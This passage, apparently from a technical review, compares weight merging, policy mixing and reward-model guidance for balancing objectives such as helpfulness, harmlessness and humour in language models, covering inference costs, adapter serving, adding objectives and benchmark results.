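|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight merging | 70B | 140 GB | 140 GB | 140 billion |
| Guidance, joint reward model | 77B | 154 GB | 154 GB | 154 billion |
| Guidance, three reward models | 91B | 182 GB | 154 GB | 182 billion |
| MOD-w2s | 98B | 196 GB | 154 GB | 196 billion |
| Policy mixing | 210B | 420 GB | 140 GB | 420 billion |

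With full models, merging fits on two 80 GB GPUs, guidance with three reward models needs three GPUs, and mixing needs six. Merging still requires disk space for all three policies (210B parameters, or 420 GB), because the developer needs them to create a new merge for a different balance.

LoRA adapters remove most of the difference in memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the storage for N adapted models as S_b + N·S_a, where S_b is the size of the base model and S_a the size of one adapter. Lin and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices. On Llama 2 70B, such an adapter has about 22 million parameters and occupies 45 MB, too little to show in the table. Three reward models can also share one 7B model through adapters, so a joint reward model saves little extra memory.

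The adapters do not reduce the number of operations. Each policy's adapter changes the features in the first adapted layer, so the system has to compute every later layer separately for each policy. Mixing three adapters on one 70B model still takes 420 billion operations per token.

Each model also needs memory to cache the keys and values of every earlier token in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. One model can't use another's cache. In the Llama 2 family, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token for the 70B model and 0.52 MB for the 7B model. The larger model needs less because groups of its attention heads share keys and values.

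For a 4,000-token conversation, the caches take up 1.3 GB for a merged model, 3.4 GB for guidance with a joint reward model, 3.9 GB for mixing and 7.6 GB for guidance with three reward models. With 20 such conversations running at once and LoRA adapters used throughout, guidance with three reward models needs about 306 GB in total, while mixing needs 219 GB. A developer who picks guidance to save memory should therefore check the reward model's cache as well as its parameter count. Guidance still takes less than half as many operations as mixing.

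### Do measured times match the counts?

If parameter counts determined speed, the ratio between two methods' running times would equal the ratio between the parameters they use per token. Three papers report enough to check this:

| Comparison | Parameters per token | Expected ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM's test: three reward models against one | 10.3B, 8.1B | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| PARM's test: MOD-w2s against one reward model | 11.4B, 8.1B | 1.41 | 1.51 |
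| UniARM's test: three reward models against one | 34B, 20B | 1.70 | 2.14 |
| Swiss-Knife's test: mixing three policies against the plain model | 21B, 7B | 3.00 | 3.03 |

In the first test, Lin and colleagues generated 512 tokens on one A40 GPU, with 1.1B reward models guiding a 7B base model. MOD-w2s took 58.98 seconds, GenARM 48.39 and PARM 38.96. Their description of PARM as k times faster than GenARM applies only to the reward models' share of the work. GenARM's two extra reward models added 9.4 seconds, or about 4.7 each. If PARM's single reward model also took about 4.7 seconds, the base model accounted for about 34 of the 39 seconds, and a faster reward model could not have brought the total below 34.

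A joint reward model saves more when the reward models are larger relative to the base model. Xie and colleagues used 7B reward models to guide a 13B base model on one A800 GPU. GenARM took 18.61 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.69 seconds. That gain is larger than one would expect from the parameter counts. In the 70B example, replacing three reward models with one would cut the operations by only 15%.

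Generation time depends far more on how a method scores unfinished text than on how many models it runs. Xu and colleagues timed four methods on one RTX A6000, each with a 7B base model and a 7B reward model. Generating 128 tokens took GenARM 7.28 seconds, ARGS 7.74, CARDS 87.09 and Transfer-Q 130.53. Transfer-Q writes an ending for each of ten candidates at every step, so even with endings cut to 20 tokens, it wrote about 25,600 tokens to produce 128. It wrote 200 times as many tokens as it produced but took only 18 times as long as GenARM, probably in part because a GPU can extend all ten candidates together.

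Karmakar and colleagues also found large differences in speed. Their plain 7B model generated 24.5 tokens per second, compared with 8.08 for mixing, 4.05 for ARGS and 2.13 for Swiss-Knife. A 300-token answer would therefore take 12 seconds with the plain model, 37 with mixing and 141 with Swiss-Knife. Swiss-Knife is slow because each adapter scores seven drafts of every step. With one adapter instead of three, it reached 4.83 tokens per second, which implies that each extra adapter added about 131 milliseconds per token. Nearly all of that time went on scoring, since switching between loaded adapters took only 0.05 milliseconds.

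ARGS was about as fast as GenARM in Xu and colleagues' test, but half as fast as mixing in this one. The two tests used different settings and software, so a method's time in one paper is weak evidence of its time in another.

### Training costs

Merging and mixing start from the same k policies, so they take the same compute to train. The training algorithm can affect compute more than the route does. Shi and colleagues trained their 7B policies on RTX A6000 GPUs, using three workers for 18 hours for each PPO run and two workers for three hours for each DPO run. If each worker had its own GPU, a PPO run took 54 GPU hours and a DPO run took 6. The two algorithms ran on different tasks, so the ninefold difference is only a rough guide.

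PPO takes longer partly because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. It can also need more memory. *EpiLoRA* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often keeps one copy of the base model for generating responses and another for training, even when only a LoRA adapter changes. Two 16-bit copies of a 27B model take 108 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU, and two copies of a 70B model would take 280 GB. DPO and the reward models in GenARM learn from existing preference pairs, so neither needs the copy used to generate responses.

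Guidance reduces the computing resources needed for training because the trained models can be small. Full training with the usual Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. That is 1,120 GB for a 70B policy and 112 GB for a 7B reward model, excluding the intermediate results of each pass. Xu and colleagues could guide a 65B model with their 7B reward models, but lacked the computing resources to train 65B models for comparison.

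A joint reward model takes less computation to run than k separate ones, but training it does not take k times less. PARM processes a batch from each objective's data at every training step, so one pass through the data takes about as much computation as one pass for each of the separate models. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two passes and GenARM's reward models for one. UniARM adds another batch at each step for its combined labels, which also take computation to create.

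A developer can weigh using less compute for training against using less at run time. Full training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and DPO needs two more for the reference model. With 10 million training tokens per objective, training three 70B policies with DPO takes about 1.7 × 10^19 operations, while training three 7B reward models takes about 1.3 × 10^18.

A merged model uses 42 billion fewer operations per generated token than guidance by three reward models. These savings offset the compute used for its extra training after about 370 million tokens, or 740,000 replies of 500 tokens. A busy public service would soon generate that many, but a small company's internal tool might never do so. Mixing full-size policies uses more total compute than guidance at any volume in this example, because it takes more both to train and to run.

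### Many users with different balances

The calculation above assumes that everyone uses the same merged model. Users who want different balances need different copies, because a merged model has the preference vector built into its weights. *CaraServe* (2024) describes the same problem for ordinary LoRA adapters: a base model can have only one adapter merged into it at a time, so n merged variants require n copies.

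In the 70B example, merging takes 280 GB to serve two balances at once, more than the 182 GB for guidance with three reward models. Serving four balances takes 560 GB, more than the 420 GB for mixing. Merging full models therefore suits a service with a few fixed settings, such as one for the outdoor-sports app and another for the children's service, better than a service where each user adjusts the balance with a slider.

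Separate copies also use the GPU inefficiently. *A Note on LoRA* (2024) explains that when a model generates text, the speed of most operations is limited by reading data from memory rather than by arithmetic. If several users share a batch, the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Suppose 20 users each want a different balance. Generating one more token for everyone requires reading 2,800 GB of weights with 20 merged models, 420 GB with mixing and 182 GB with guidance.

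Mixing and guidance with separate reward models can each process users with different preferences in one batch because they apply the preference vector only after the models have made their predictions. All 20 users' texts go through the same models, and the system then combines each user's predictions using that user's preference weights.

A joint reward model needs more care because the preference vector changes its internal calculations. Xie and colleagues show how to fold UniARM's scaling and shifting into the reward model's weights and biases. This removes the extra computation, but that copy of the reward model then works for only one balance of preferences. To serve users with different balances in the same batch, the system would have to keep these steps separate. In a 7B reward model with 96 adapted matrices, UniARM would still need only about 790,000 numbers per user, or 1.6 MB.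 PARM would need only 1,536, because just one 4 × 4 block changes in each adapter.

### Merging without a merged copy

LoRA offers a way around the problem of separate merged copies. For one layer with weights W and input x,

(W + Σ w_i B_i A_i) x = Wx + Σ w_i B_i A_i x

The right side gives the same result as the merged model on the left but leaves the base weights unchanged, so the w_i can differ between users in one batch. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) uses the right-hand formula to combine adapters for different tasks, with weights that depend on the prompt. Using the same formula with preference adapters would give every user a personal merge in a single pass through the base model.

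Systems that serve many LoRA adapters already do most of what this requires. In the usual design, described in *InfiniLoRA* (2026), the GPU computes Wx for the whole batch together, computes each request's adapter term separately and adds the two. *Punica* (2023), an early system of this kind, reached 12 times the throughput of other serving systems at the time and added only two milliseconds per token. The field has grown quickly since then, and *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) examines 62 papers on it.

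Keeping adapters separate adds delay and lowers throughput. *EpiLoRA* measures both effects in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and reduces them by computing the adapters in the same GPU operation as the base model. Adapters of different ranks also slow each other down when they share a server. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) places them by rank and demand, which raised throughput by up to two times and cut the number of GPUs by up to half.

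Preference blending should be easier than the workloads multi-adapter serving systems are built for. A general server may hold adapters from hundreds of customers and have to move them in and out of GPU memory. A service with three objectives uses the same three adapters for every user and changes only their mixing weights. The adapters usually have the same rank, and all three can stay in memory.

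Other adapter types can take even less space per customer. *Scute* (2026) serves adapters made of a few learned vectors, which take up a few megabytes for each customer. One RTX A6000 held the adapters of 1,024 customers and delivered 932 tokens per second, compared with 464 for a standard engine. UniARM's scaling and shifting vectors have a similar form, so the same approach might suit a joint reward model.

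For image generation, *LoRASpace* (2026) compares merging adapters before generation with a method similar to policy mixing, which runs the model once per adapter and combines the outputs. It builds a compact structure shared by all the adapters, so one pass can serve any combination. With many adapters, this was up to 6.1 times faster than running them separately, and image quality was as good or better. Language models may respond differently, because adding up the adapters' effects in every layer is weight merging rather than policy mixing, and it carries the risks of merging.

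Mixing can also use multi-adapter serving to respond faster. The system can put three copies of a user's text into one batch, each with a different adapter, and read the base weights once for all three. When the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, this should take much less than three times as long as a single pass. The threefold slowdown in Karmakar and colleagues' test probably reflects running the adapters one after another. On a busy server, the extra arithmetic would still leave less capacity for other users.

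### Faster guided and mixed decoding

Speculative decoding also uses the time GPUs spend reading weights. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the rule for accepting each token: the probability of acceptance is the large model's probability for the token divided by the draft model's, capped at 1. At the first rejection, the system draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution and discards the remaining draft tokens. The output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own, and generation is typically two to three times faster.

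If the system accepts each drafted token with probability a and the draft has n tokens, one round produces on average

(1 − a^(n+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and n = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens for each pass of the large model.

Speculative decoding needs only the target's next-token probabilities, so the target can also be a mixture or a guided model. Each model in the combination checks the drafted tokens in one pass, and the system applies the acceptance rule to the combined probabilities. The speed-up depends on how well the draft model predicts those probabilities. A user with an unusual balance might get slower answers, because the combined model would reject more drafts. Merged models can use speculative decoding too, so they keep their speed advantage.

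Other work builds the reward into the drafting. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) notes that earlier methods assume a draft model without preference tuning, and it uses speculative sampling itself to guide a strong model with a weaker one. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, have a small model write candidates and use a reward model to choose among them, with a correction that approximates the result of guiding the large model. On mathematics and science questions, this took up to 28% less total time than sampling the candidates from the large model, and in some settings it was also more accurate. They used a single reward, so a multi-objective version would also have to compute a weighted score for every candidate.

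## What does it take to add, change or remove an objective?

Suppose the outdoor-sports app already balances helpfulness and harmlessness, and its operator now wants funnier answers. The table shows what the operator would have to train for this change and for some later ones:

| Change | Separate reward models | Joint reward model | Policy mixing | Weight merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add humour | 1 small model | 1 small model, on data for all three objectives | 1 policy | 1 policy |
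| Then replace the base model | Nothing, if the tokenizer matches | Nothing, if the tokenizer matches | 3 policies | 3 policies |
| Stop using humour | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Change only the weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Adding humour

To add humour with separate reward models, the operator needs pairs of replies in which one is funnier, and trains a third autoregressive reward model on them. Existing reward models can label the pairs, as they did for Xie and colleagues' UniARM. The new model adds a factor, π_humour^(α_3/β), to Xu and colleagues' decoding rule. Setting α_3 to zero restores the old system exactly, so the operator can try humour on a few users and withdraw it without retesting anything else.

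Mixing and merging need a new tuned policy instead. In both, the objectives' weights normally sum to one, so adding humour means lowering the other weights, for example from 0.5 each to 0.4 each to give humour 0.2. With guidance, the operator can keep 0.5 and 0.5 and add 0.2 for humour. A mixture could match this only by dividing by the base model's probability raised to the power 0.2, which requires running the base model too.

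A joint reward model has no separate part for each objective, so adding humour to PARM means repeating the whole training run. The operator must still have the helpfulness and harmlessness data to do this. The architecture barely changes. The layer that reads the preference vector gains a third input, which adds 16 weights per adapted matrix, or 1,536 in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Training only those weights would be quick, but the adapter could then represent humour only through new combinations of features it had learned for the other two objectives. Lin and colleagues instead train all parts of the adapter together.

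UniARM's adapter stays the same size when objectives are added, because it represents each one by a short written description, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing" for humour. An operator could give a trained UniARM a description of a new objective, and it would produce token scores. But Xie and colleagues tested only objectives that UniARM had trained on, so there is no evidence that those scores would be useful.

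Even with the humour weight at zero, a retrained joint model may score tokens differently from the old one, so the operator has to test helpfulness and harmlessness again. In return, the app runs one reward model instead of three, and in both papers' tests the joint models followed the requested balance more closely. Merging involves a similar choice. LambdaMix trains its adapters together so that they merge well, and a humour adapter trained later would not have been part of that joint training.

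### What the 0.05-millisecond swap leaves out

Karmakar and colleagues report that Swiss-Knife can change its objectives in 0.05 milliseconds, the time it takes to switch from one adapter to another. All its adapters share one copy of the 7-billion-parameter scoring model. Changing the weights takes no extra time.

The figure assumes that the adapter already exists. To add humour, the operator would first have to collect preference pairs and train an adapter on that particular scoring model with DPO. Choosing the decoding settings is more work. Karmakar and colleagues ran an automated search over six settings for each objective, and the best values differed widely:

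| Objective | Best selection temperature | Best number of drafts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.69 | 7 |
| Harmlessness | 11.22 | 11 |
| Honesty | 21.03 | 3 |

A higher temperature makes the final choice among drafts more random. The combined system uses a temperature of 8 and seven drafts, which are roughly the averages of the best settings for its three objectives. Adding a fourth objective would require another search for its best settings, which would shift the averages used for the other three.

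### Could the operator use an existing model?

The operator might prefer to download a comedy-writing model rather than train one. Merging has the strictest requirements because the comedy model must share the other policies' architecture and starting model.

Mixing requires only that the models share a tokenizer. But a downloaded model would probably not share the other policies' reference model and β, so the operator would have to find good mixing weights by testing.

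Token-level guidance also needs a shared tokenizer. The operator would need the untuned version of the comedy model as well, to subtract its logits as in proxy-tuning.

Methods that score whole sentences or steps have the loosest requirements, because the scorer can split the finished text with its own tokenizer and doesn't have to share one with the model that wrote it.

### Replacing the base model

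A new base model makes all the tuned policies out of date, since a mixture of them would contain nothing of the new model. A LoRA adapter may not fit the new model's matrices, and even if it does, its values were trained for the old weights. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation, where developers must repeat the tuning for every model, reward and version. Its solution, which resembles proxy-tuning, steers a model using an existing pair of models, one of them already tuned for the reward.

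Reward models can carry over. Xu and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter reward model with base models of three sizes. Lin and colleagues, and later Xie and colleagues, trained reward models from Alpaca-7B and then used them to guide both Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-65B. The mean inner product (MIP) rose with the larger base model for every method:

| Reward model | Guiding the 7B model | Guiding the 65B model |
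|---|---|---|
| GenARM, in Lin and colleagues' test | 0.80 | 1.81 |
| PARM, in Lin and colleagues' test | 2.59 | 3.46 |
| UniARM, in Xie and colleagues' test | 3.58 | 3.76 |

Some of the increase may come from the larger model writing better answers anyway, but the reward models clearly still worked after the base model changed.

These tests all stay within one model family. Lin and colleagues came closest to testing across families when they used reward models built on TinyLlama to guide Llama 2. Different developers trained the two models, but TinyLlama copies Llama 2's architecture and tokenizer.

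A change of tokenizer is a bigger obstacle. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000, so a reward model built for Llama 2 cannot score most of Llama 3's tokens. Converting both models' predictions to bytes might solve this, as it did for proxy-tuning.

Replacing the base model also changes the values that a value model should predict, although Mudgal and colleagues' value model still worked well with larger models from the same family.

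With Swiss-Knife, the operator could replace the 3-billion-parameter drafting model and keep all the adapters, but replacing the 7-billion-parameter scoring model would mean retraining every adapter. A new drafting model could still change which drafts win the tournament, because half of each comparison depends on the probability the drafting model assigns to the text. Karmakar and colleagues tested only one pair of models.

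### Removing an objective or changing its weight

If users dislike the jokes, the operator can set the weight on humour to zero. With separate reward models or mixing, the system can then unload the humour model and run faster. With merging, the operator merges the remaining policies again, which is possible only if the company kept them.

Setting humour's weight to zero in a joint reward model stops the system from aiming for humour, but the humour data has still shaped the parameters that all objectives share. If the operator loses the right to use that data, for example, it has to retrain the joint model without the data, whereas with separate models it can just delete the humour model.

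Changing the objectives' weights never requires training, but it can require reprocessing the conversation so far. Mixing and separate reward models apply the weights after each model has made its predictions, so the stored keys and values for earlier tokens remain valid. In a merged model, and in PARM and UniARM, the weights affect those keys and values, so the system has to process the conversation again after a change to get an exact result.

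### Objectives that exist only as a scorer or a rule

The new objective may not come with preference data. It could be defined by a commercial service that scores finished text for humour, or by a rule such as "no reply over 100 words".

Methods that choose among drafts can use such a scorer directly. Karmakar and colleagues' framework accepts any function that returns a score and a measure of uncertainty for each draft, although their experiments used trained adapters. Calling an outside service could be slow and expensive, since a ten-step reply with seven drafts per step would take 70 calls.

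A value model avoids these calls at run time. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* trains one value model per objective by minimising

Σ_t (V(x, y_≤t) − r(x,y))²

over responses that the base model writes, where y_≤t is the response up to token t. The formula uses only the final score r(x,y), so it doesn't matter how the scorer works, and the operator would pay for only one score per training reply.

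Autoregressive reward models need preference pairs, which a scorer can supply by rating two replies and labelling the higher-rated one as better. A yes-or-no rule is less convenient because it can label a pair only when one reply passes and the other fails.

Mixing and merging can also use a black-box scorer, since reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response. Rame and colleagues tuned image-captioning models this way for BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that measure how much a caption overlaps with captions written by people.

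None of these methods guarantees that the output will obey a rule. Suppose breaking a rule lowers the reward by three points, the rule has a weight of one-third and β is 1. Under the common target, a reply that breaks the rule is then only about 2.7 times less likely than an otherwise equal reply that obeys it. A strict rule should therefore be a separate check that rejects text. Karmakar and colleagues similarly suggest using a threshold to remove harmful drafts before the final choice.

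### Does a new objective disturb the old ones?

Leaving the old models untouched doesn't mean that the app's behaviour on the old objectives stays the same. Take the earlier GenARM example about hunting, with weights of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. The humour model's probabilities here are invented:

| First token | Before humour | Humour model | After adding humour with weight 0.2 |
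|---|---|---|---|
| "Deer" | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| "Check" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| "Sorry" | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The humour model gives low scores to advice about local rules, so the app now offers that advice less often, although neither the harmlessness model nor its weight has changed. In Chen and colleagues' CAGE, the KL penalty grows with the number of objectives, so adding humour can also weaken the steering towards the other two even if their weights stay the same.

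Karmakar and colleagues' results allow an indirect test with honesty as the new objective. Each cell shows the score with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, followed by the score with equal weights on all three objectives. Higher is better, and quality includes helpfulness:

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 0.703, 0.708 | 0.970, 0.972 | 0.672, 0.649 |
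| Swiss-Knife | 0.787, 0.801 | 0.968, 0.960 | 0.694, 0.685 |
| Policy mixing | 0.360, 0.328 | 0.991, 0.992 | 0.422, 0.374 |
| Weight merging | 0.675, 0.709 | 0.993, 0.974 | 0.686, 0.669 |

The unguided model ignores the weights given to the objectives, so its scores change only by chance. Across all seven sets of weights, its scores varied by up to 0.049 for quality, 0.013 for safety and 0.033 for honesty. Compared with that variation, Swiss-Knife's scores on the older objectives did not measurably change, while merging may have slightly reduced safety. But honesty did not improve with any of the three methods, so adding it is a weak test of whether a new objective disturbs older ones.

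Rame and colleagues tested additions more directly in image captioning. They tuned one network for each of five caption metrics, then added the networks one at a time to an equally weighted average. Each addition widened the range of metrics on which the average did well. The average of all five beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, for which the starting model was already optimised. All five metrics compare captions with human-written ones, so they conflict much less than humour and harmlessness might.

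A harder case from the same paper used three networks, each tuned to locate small, medium or large objects in images. Tuning for small objects made the model worse at locating large ones. An equal average of the three networks performed about as well as the starting model, so the gains from tuning largely cancelled out. Retraining on all three rewards together did no better, which suggests that the conflict between the objectives caused the problem, not merging itself.

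Tests with many objectives are rare for language models. Xu and colleagues used two, and PARM, UniARM and Swiss-Knife have been tested with at most three. Rame and colleagues averaged policies tuned for four reward models, but only with equal weights, and all four reward models measured whether an assistant's answer was adequate.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* uses up to ten objectives, but it doesn't let the user set their weights. The base model writes several candidate blocks of text, and a separate value model scores them for each objective. Starting from equal weights, the system repeatedly shifts weight towards objectives with low expected scores, then picks the block with the highest weighted total. The method consistently achieved higher rewards than the alternatives on the worst-performing objective. This doesn't show that the first nine objectives keep their scores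 when a tenth is added. A humour objective whose value model scores every block low could receive most of the weight, so the operator would first have to put the scores on a common scale.

Research on other kinds of decision-making suggests that larger numbers of objectives would be harder to handle. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) reports that many evolutionary algorithms that work well for a few objectives scale poorly to more. The number of outcomes that no other outcome dominates typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The number of possible balances also grows quickly. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 preference vectors for three objectives and 92,378 for ten. A joint reward model would have to learn to respond correctly across that range, and its developers could test only a tiny part of it.

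## Which route gives the best trade-offs in direct comparisons?

Guidance has come first in most direct comparisons and merging has usually come last, but teams that used the same base model and data have ranked the same methods in opposite orders. In each paper compared here, the new method also beat every other alternative to retraining that it was tested against.

### Early tests against merging and retraining

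In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared mixing with merging on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on the three objectives, mixing achieved 12.8% more overall reward than merging, but it scored lower than a retrained model on harmlessness and humour.

The size of this lead is hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Suppose merging scored 1.00 and mixing scored 1.128. Adding one point to every response's reward would not change which responses the reward model prefers, but it would cut the lead from 12.8% to 6.4%.

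Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on helpfulness and harmlessness, with Alpaca-7B as the frozen model. Alpaca is a 2023 version of LLaMA trained on examples of instruction following, without preference tuning. GenARM beat merging and roughly matched models retrained for each balance between the two goals.

### All three routes on Alpaca-7B

Lin and colleagues tested all three routes together in 2025, again with Alpaca-7B. They used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of paired answers to risky questions, with each pair labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained on 8,000 examples, tested on 1,500, and tried 11 balances of the two objectives. Two published reward models scored the answers.

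At equal weights, PARM's answer to a request for help with insurance fraud began as advice on how to avoid getting caught. It then told the user to file accurate claims, keep documents and ask a lawyer if in doubt. With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer described ways to commit the fraud.

Xie and colleagues later repeated the test and added UniARM. Chen and colleagues also used Alpaca-7B and this dataset to test CAGE, the method that treats objectives as players in a game. The table gives the hypervolumes from all three papers:

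| Method | Route | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Merging | 69.79 | 68.54 | not tested |
| MOD | Mixing | 89.96 | 88.73 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | Guidance, separate reward models | 99.34 | 97.68 | 110.66 |
| PARM | Guidance, joint reward model | 113.38 | 108.95 | 102.64 |
| UniARM | Guidance, joint reward model | not tested | 129.16 | not tested |
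| CAGE | Guidance, game between reward models | not tested | not tested | 261.26 |

The four methods that appear in both of the first two columns are within 4% of their earlier values and in the same order. But Xie and colleagues copied the data split and nearly all the training settings from the earlier paper, so this agreement shows that the test gives similar numbers when another team runs it, not that its settings are fair to every method.

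The ablations (tests that remove one part of a method) suggest that most of the advantage of training one reward model for all balances depends on the design of the adapter. When Lin and colleagues removed the part of the adapter that all balances share, PARM's hypervolume fell to 104.42, only 5% above GenARM's. With Panacea's simpler adapter, it was 101.81. Without its shared part and combined labels, UniARM fell to 99.52, below the full PARM.

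PARM beat GenARM in two tests with three objectives, by 85% in the first and 22% in the second. In the first, Lin and colleagues used 1.1-billion-parameter reward models to guide Llama 2 7B Chat towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM scored 82.12, GenARM scored 44.38, and MOD-w2s, the version of mixing that steers a larger model, scored 42.92. In the second, Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide Tulu 2 13B. UniARM scored 125.62, PARM 119.16 and GenARM 97.37. Neither test included merging or ordinary mixing.

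### Does a small reward model hold back a large one?

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that GenARM-style guidance limits performance because the large frozen model ends up imitating the small reward model, which wastes the large model's extra ability. They also object that GenARM learns from one label for a whole response and has to spread it over all the tokens, so neutral words such as "and" can receive high rewards just because they appear in a preferred answer.

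LLMdoctor gets its token rewards from the frozen model itself. It prompts the model in two ways, once to be helpful and accurate and once to be unhelpful and leave out important information, and compares the log-probabilities of each token in a human-rated answer under the two prompts. Tokens with a large difference get a positive reward if people preferred the answer and a negative one if they rejected it. Other tokens get zero. A small "doctor" model learns from these rewards and then steers the large "patient" model. Shen and colleagues report that LLMdoctor clearly beats earlier guidance methods and also does better than full DPO tuning.

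GenARM's formula has a strict ceiling only in the limit of very strong guidance, because the base model's probabilities still affect the output at any finite strength. A larger base model can also help. In tests by Xie and colleagues, replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with Alpaca-65B raised GenARM's hypervolume by 14.0 points, PARM's by 11.9 and UniARM's by 2.7. UniARM, the best reward model, gained the least, as one would expect near a ceiling. But this is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the judges' scores may also leave less room for improvement at that level.

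### Why did the order reverse?

In the test by Chen and colleagues, mixing did best of the three older methods and PARM did worst. PARM also scored lower than GenARM when guiding Alpaca-65B (221.96 versus 262.23). Lin and colleagues had found PARM ahead when guiding the same model (121.73 versus 114.76).

Unequal training may partly explain why PARM beat GenARM in one paper and lost to it in another. Lin and colleagues, who found PARM better, trained it for two passes through the data and GenARM's reward models for one. Chen and colleagues, who found GenARM better, trained each adapter for 1.6 hours, so GenARM's two adapters received twice as much training time in total as PARM's single one. Unequal training can't be the whole explanation, because PARM had its largest lead in the three-objective test, where every method trained for one pass.

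The reversal between mixing and GenARM may come from the strength of the KL penalty. With perfect training, DPO produces a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). An autoregressive reward model trained with β_r learns log-probabilities equal to r/β_r plus a constant, and GenARM divides these by its decoding β. Lin and colleagues set DPO's β and β_r to 0.01 and the decoding β to 1, so mixing and GenARM both had the common target with a β of 0.01.

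GenARM's 10% lead in that test must therefore come from how closely each method approximates the target after brief training and when choosing one token at a time, rather than from a better target.

Chen and colleagues instead tuned the policies for mixing with a β of 0.1, following the original MOD paper, and kept 0.01 for GenARM. In theory, the rewards then influenced mixing only a tenth as strongly as they influenced GenARM. Mixing went from 9% behind GenARM to 3% ahead. The adapters also differed in size, with rank 64 for mixing and rank 4 for GenARM, so the test doesn't show which change mattered. But it suggests that the very weak penalty in the earlier test may have put mixing at a disadvantage. That would fit Shi and colleagues' error bound for mixing, which gets worse as policies move away from the reference model.

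Changing only the strength, β, can change a hypervolume a great deal. In the earlier example, a model can only give a direct answer about hunting or refuse. If one user weights the two objectives 0.8 and 0.2 and another weights them 0.2 and 0.8, their ideal policies cover an area of 2.06 with β = 1 and 2.74 with β = 5, measured from (−1, −1), the worst score on each objective. The rewards, users and method are the same in both cases, so testing each method at only one strength can make a better setting look like a better method.

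### How much of CAGE's lead comes from the game?

CAGE's hypervolume was more than twice GenARM's, although both used the same reward models. However, the two methods ran at different strengths. GenARM's decoding β was 1, while CAGE used τ = 0.1 with two objectives, which gives a KL penalty of strength 0.2 by Chen and colleagues' formula. CAGE's extra penalty on making any token very unlikely partly offsets this difference. CAGE also subtracts the base model's log-probability from each reward, which GenARM doesn't do.

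Chen and colleagues also tried weaker guidance. CAGE's hypervolume was 270.68 with τ = 0.2, 240.38 with 0.3 and 218.78 with 0.4. Even 218.78 is almost double GenARM's result in the main test. However, they report no results for GenARM with a smaller β, so the test can't separate the effect of the game from that of stronger guidance.

These extra tests also show how much hypervolume depends on the balances tested. The main test covered helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.8, while the extra tests used steps of 0.2 across the full range. With τ = 0.1, CAGE scored 261.26 in the main test with 50 candidate tokens per step. In the extra tests, it scored 329.37 with 20 candidates and 327.94 with 100. A setting between 20 and 100 should not score so much lower than both, so the different balances are the likely cause. CAGE+, a version that uses PARM's reward model, also scored lower in the main test,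 at 176.60 compared with 233 to 275 in the extra tests. These differences are several times larger than the 11-point spread among the three older methods.

The comparison between CAGE+ and PARM is cleaner because both take their rewards from the same trained model. CAGE+ reached 176.60, compared with 102.64 for PARM. The reward model cannot explain that difference, but the strength of guidance still could.

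CAGE's advantage over GenARM almost disappeared with three objectives. Chen and colleagues tested 31 balances of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on 200 prompts, and CAGE reached 7.26 compared with 7.17 for GenARM. CAGE's hypervolume was 42% larger for helpfulness and humour alone, but GenARM did better for harmlessness and humour alone. CAGE also took three times as long per prompt in the two-objective test, enough time for GenARM to write three answers and keep the best one.

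### The reference point can change the winner

Lin and colleagues do not state which reference point they used for hypervolume, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose method A's only outcome is (5, 1) and method B's is (2.5, 2.5):

| Reference point | Area for A | Area for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 6.25 | B |
| (−10, −10) | 165 | 156.25 | A |

A reference point far below the scores favours a method with one very high score, while one close to them favours balanced scores. Such low reference points are realistic in these tests, because single answers in Xie and colleagues' examples score as low as −22.87 for harmlessness.

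Replacing the Alpaca-7B base model with Alpaca-65B raised GenARM's hypervolume by 16% in Lin and colleagues' test and by 137% in Chen and colleagues' test. Different reference points may also explain this gap. A percentage lead in hypervolume is therefore no easier to interpret than a percentage lead in reward.

### Swiss-Knife compares the routes with an untouched model

Karmakar and colleagues report how the base model does without any steering, which the Alpaca-7B comparisons leave out. They used an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with separate adapters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tested each method on 120 prompts at seven settings of the weights. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rated the answers from 0 to 1 on nine criteria, which the paper groups into quality, safety and honesty.

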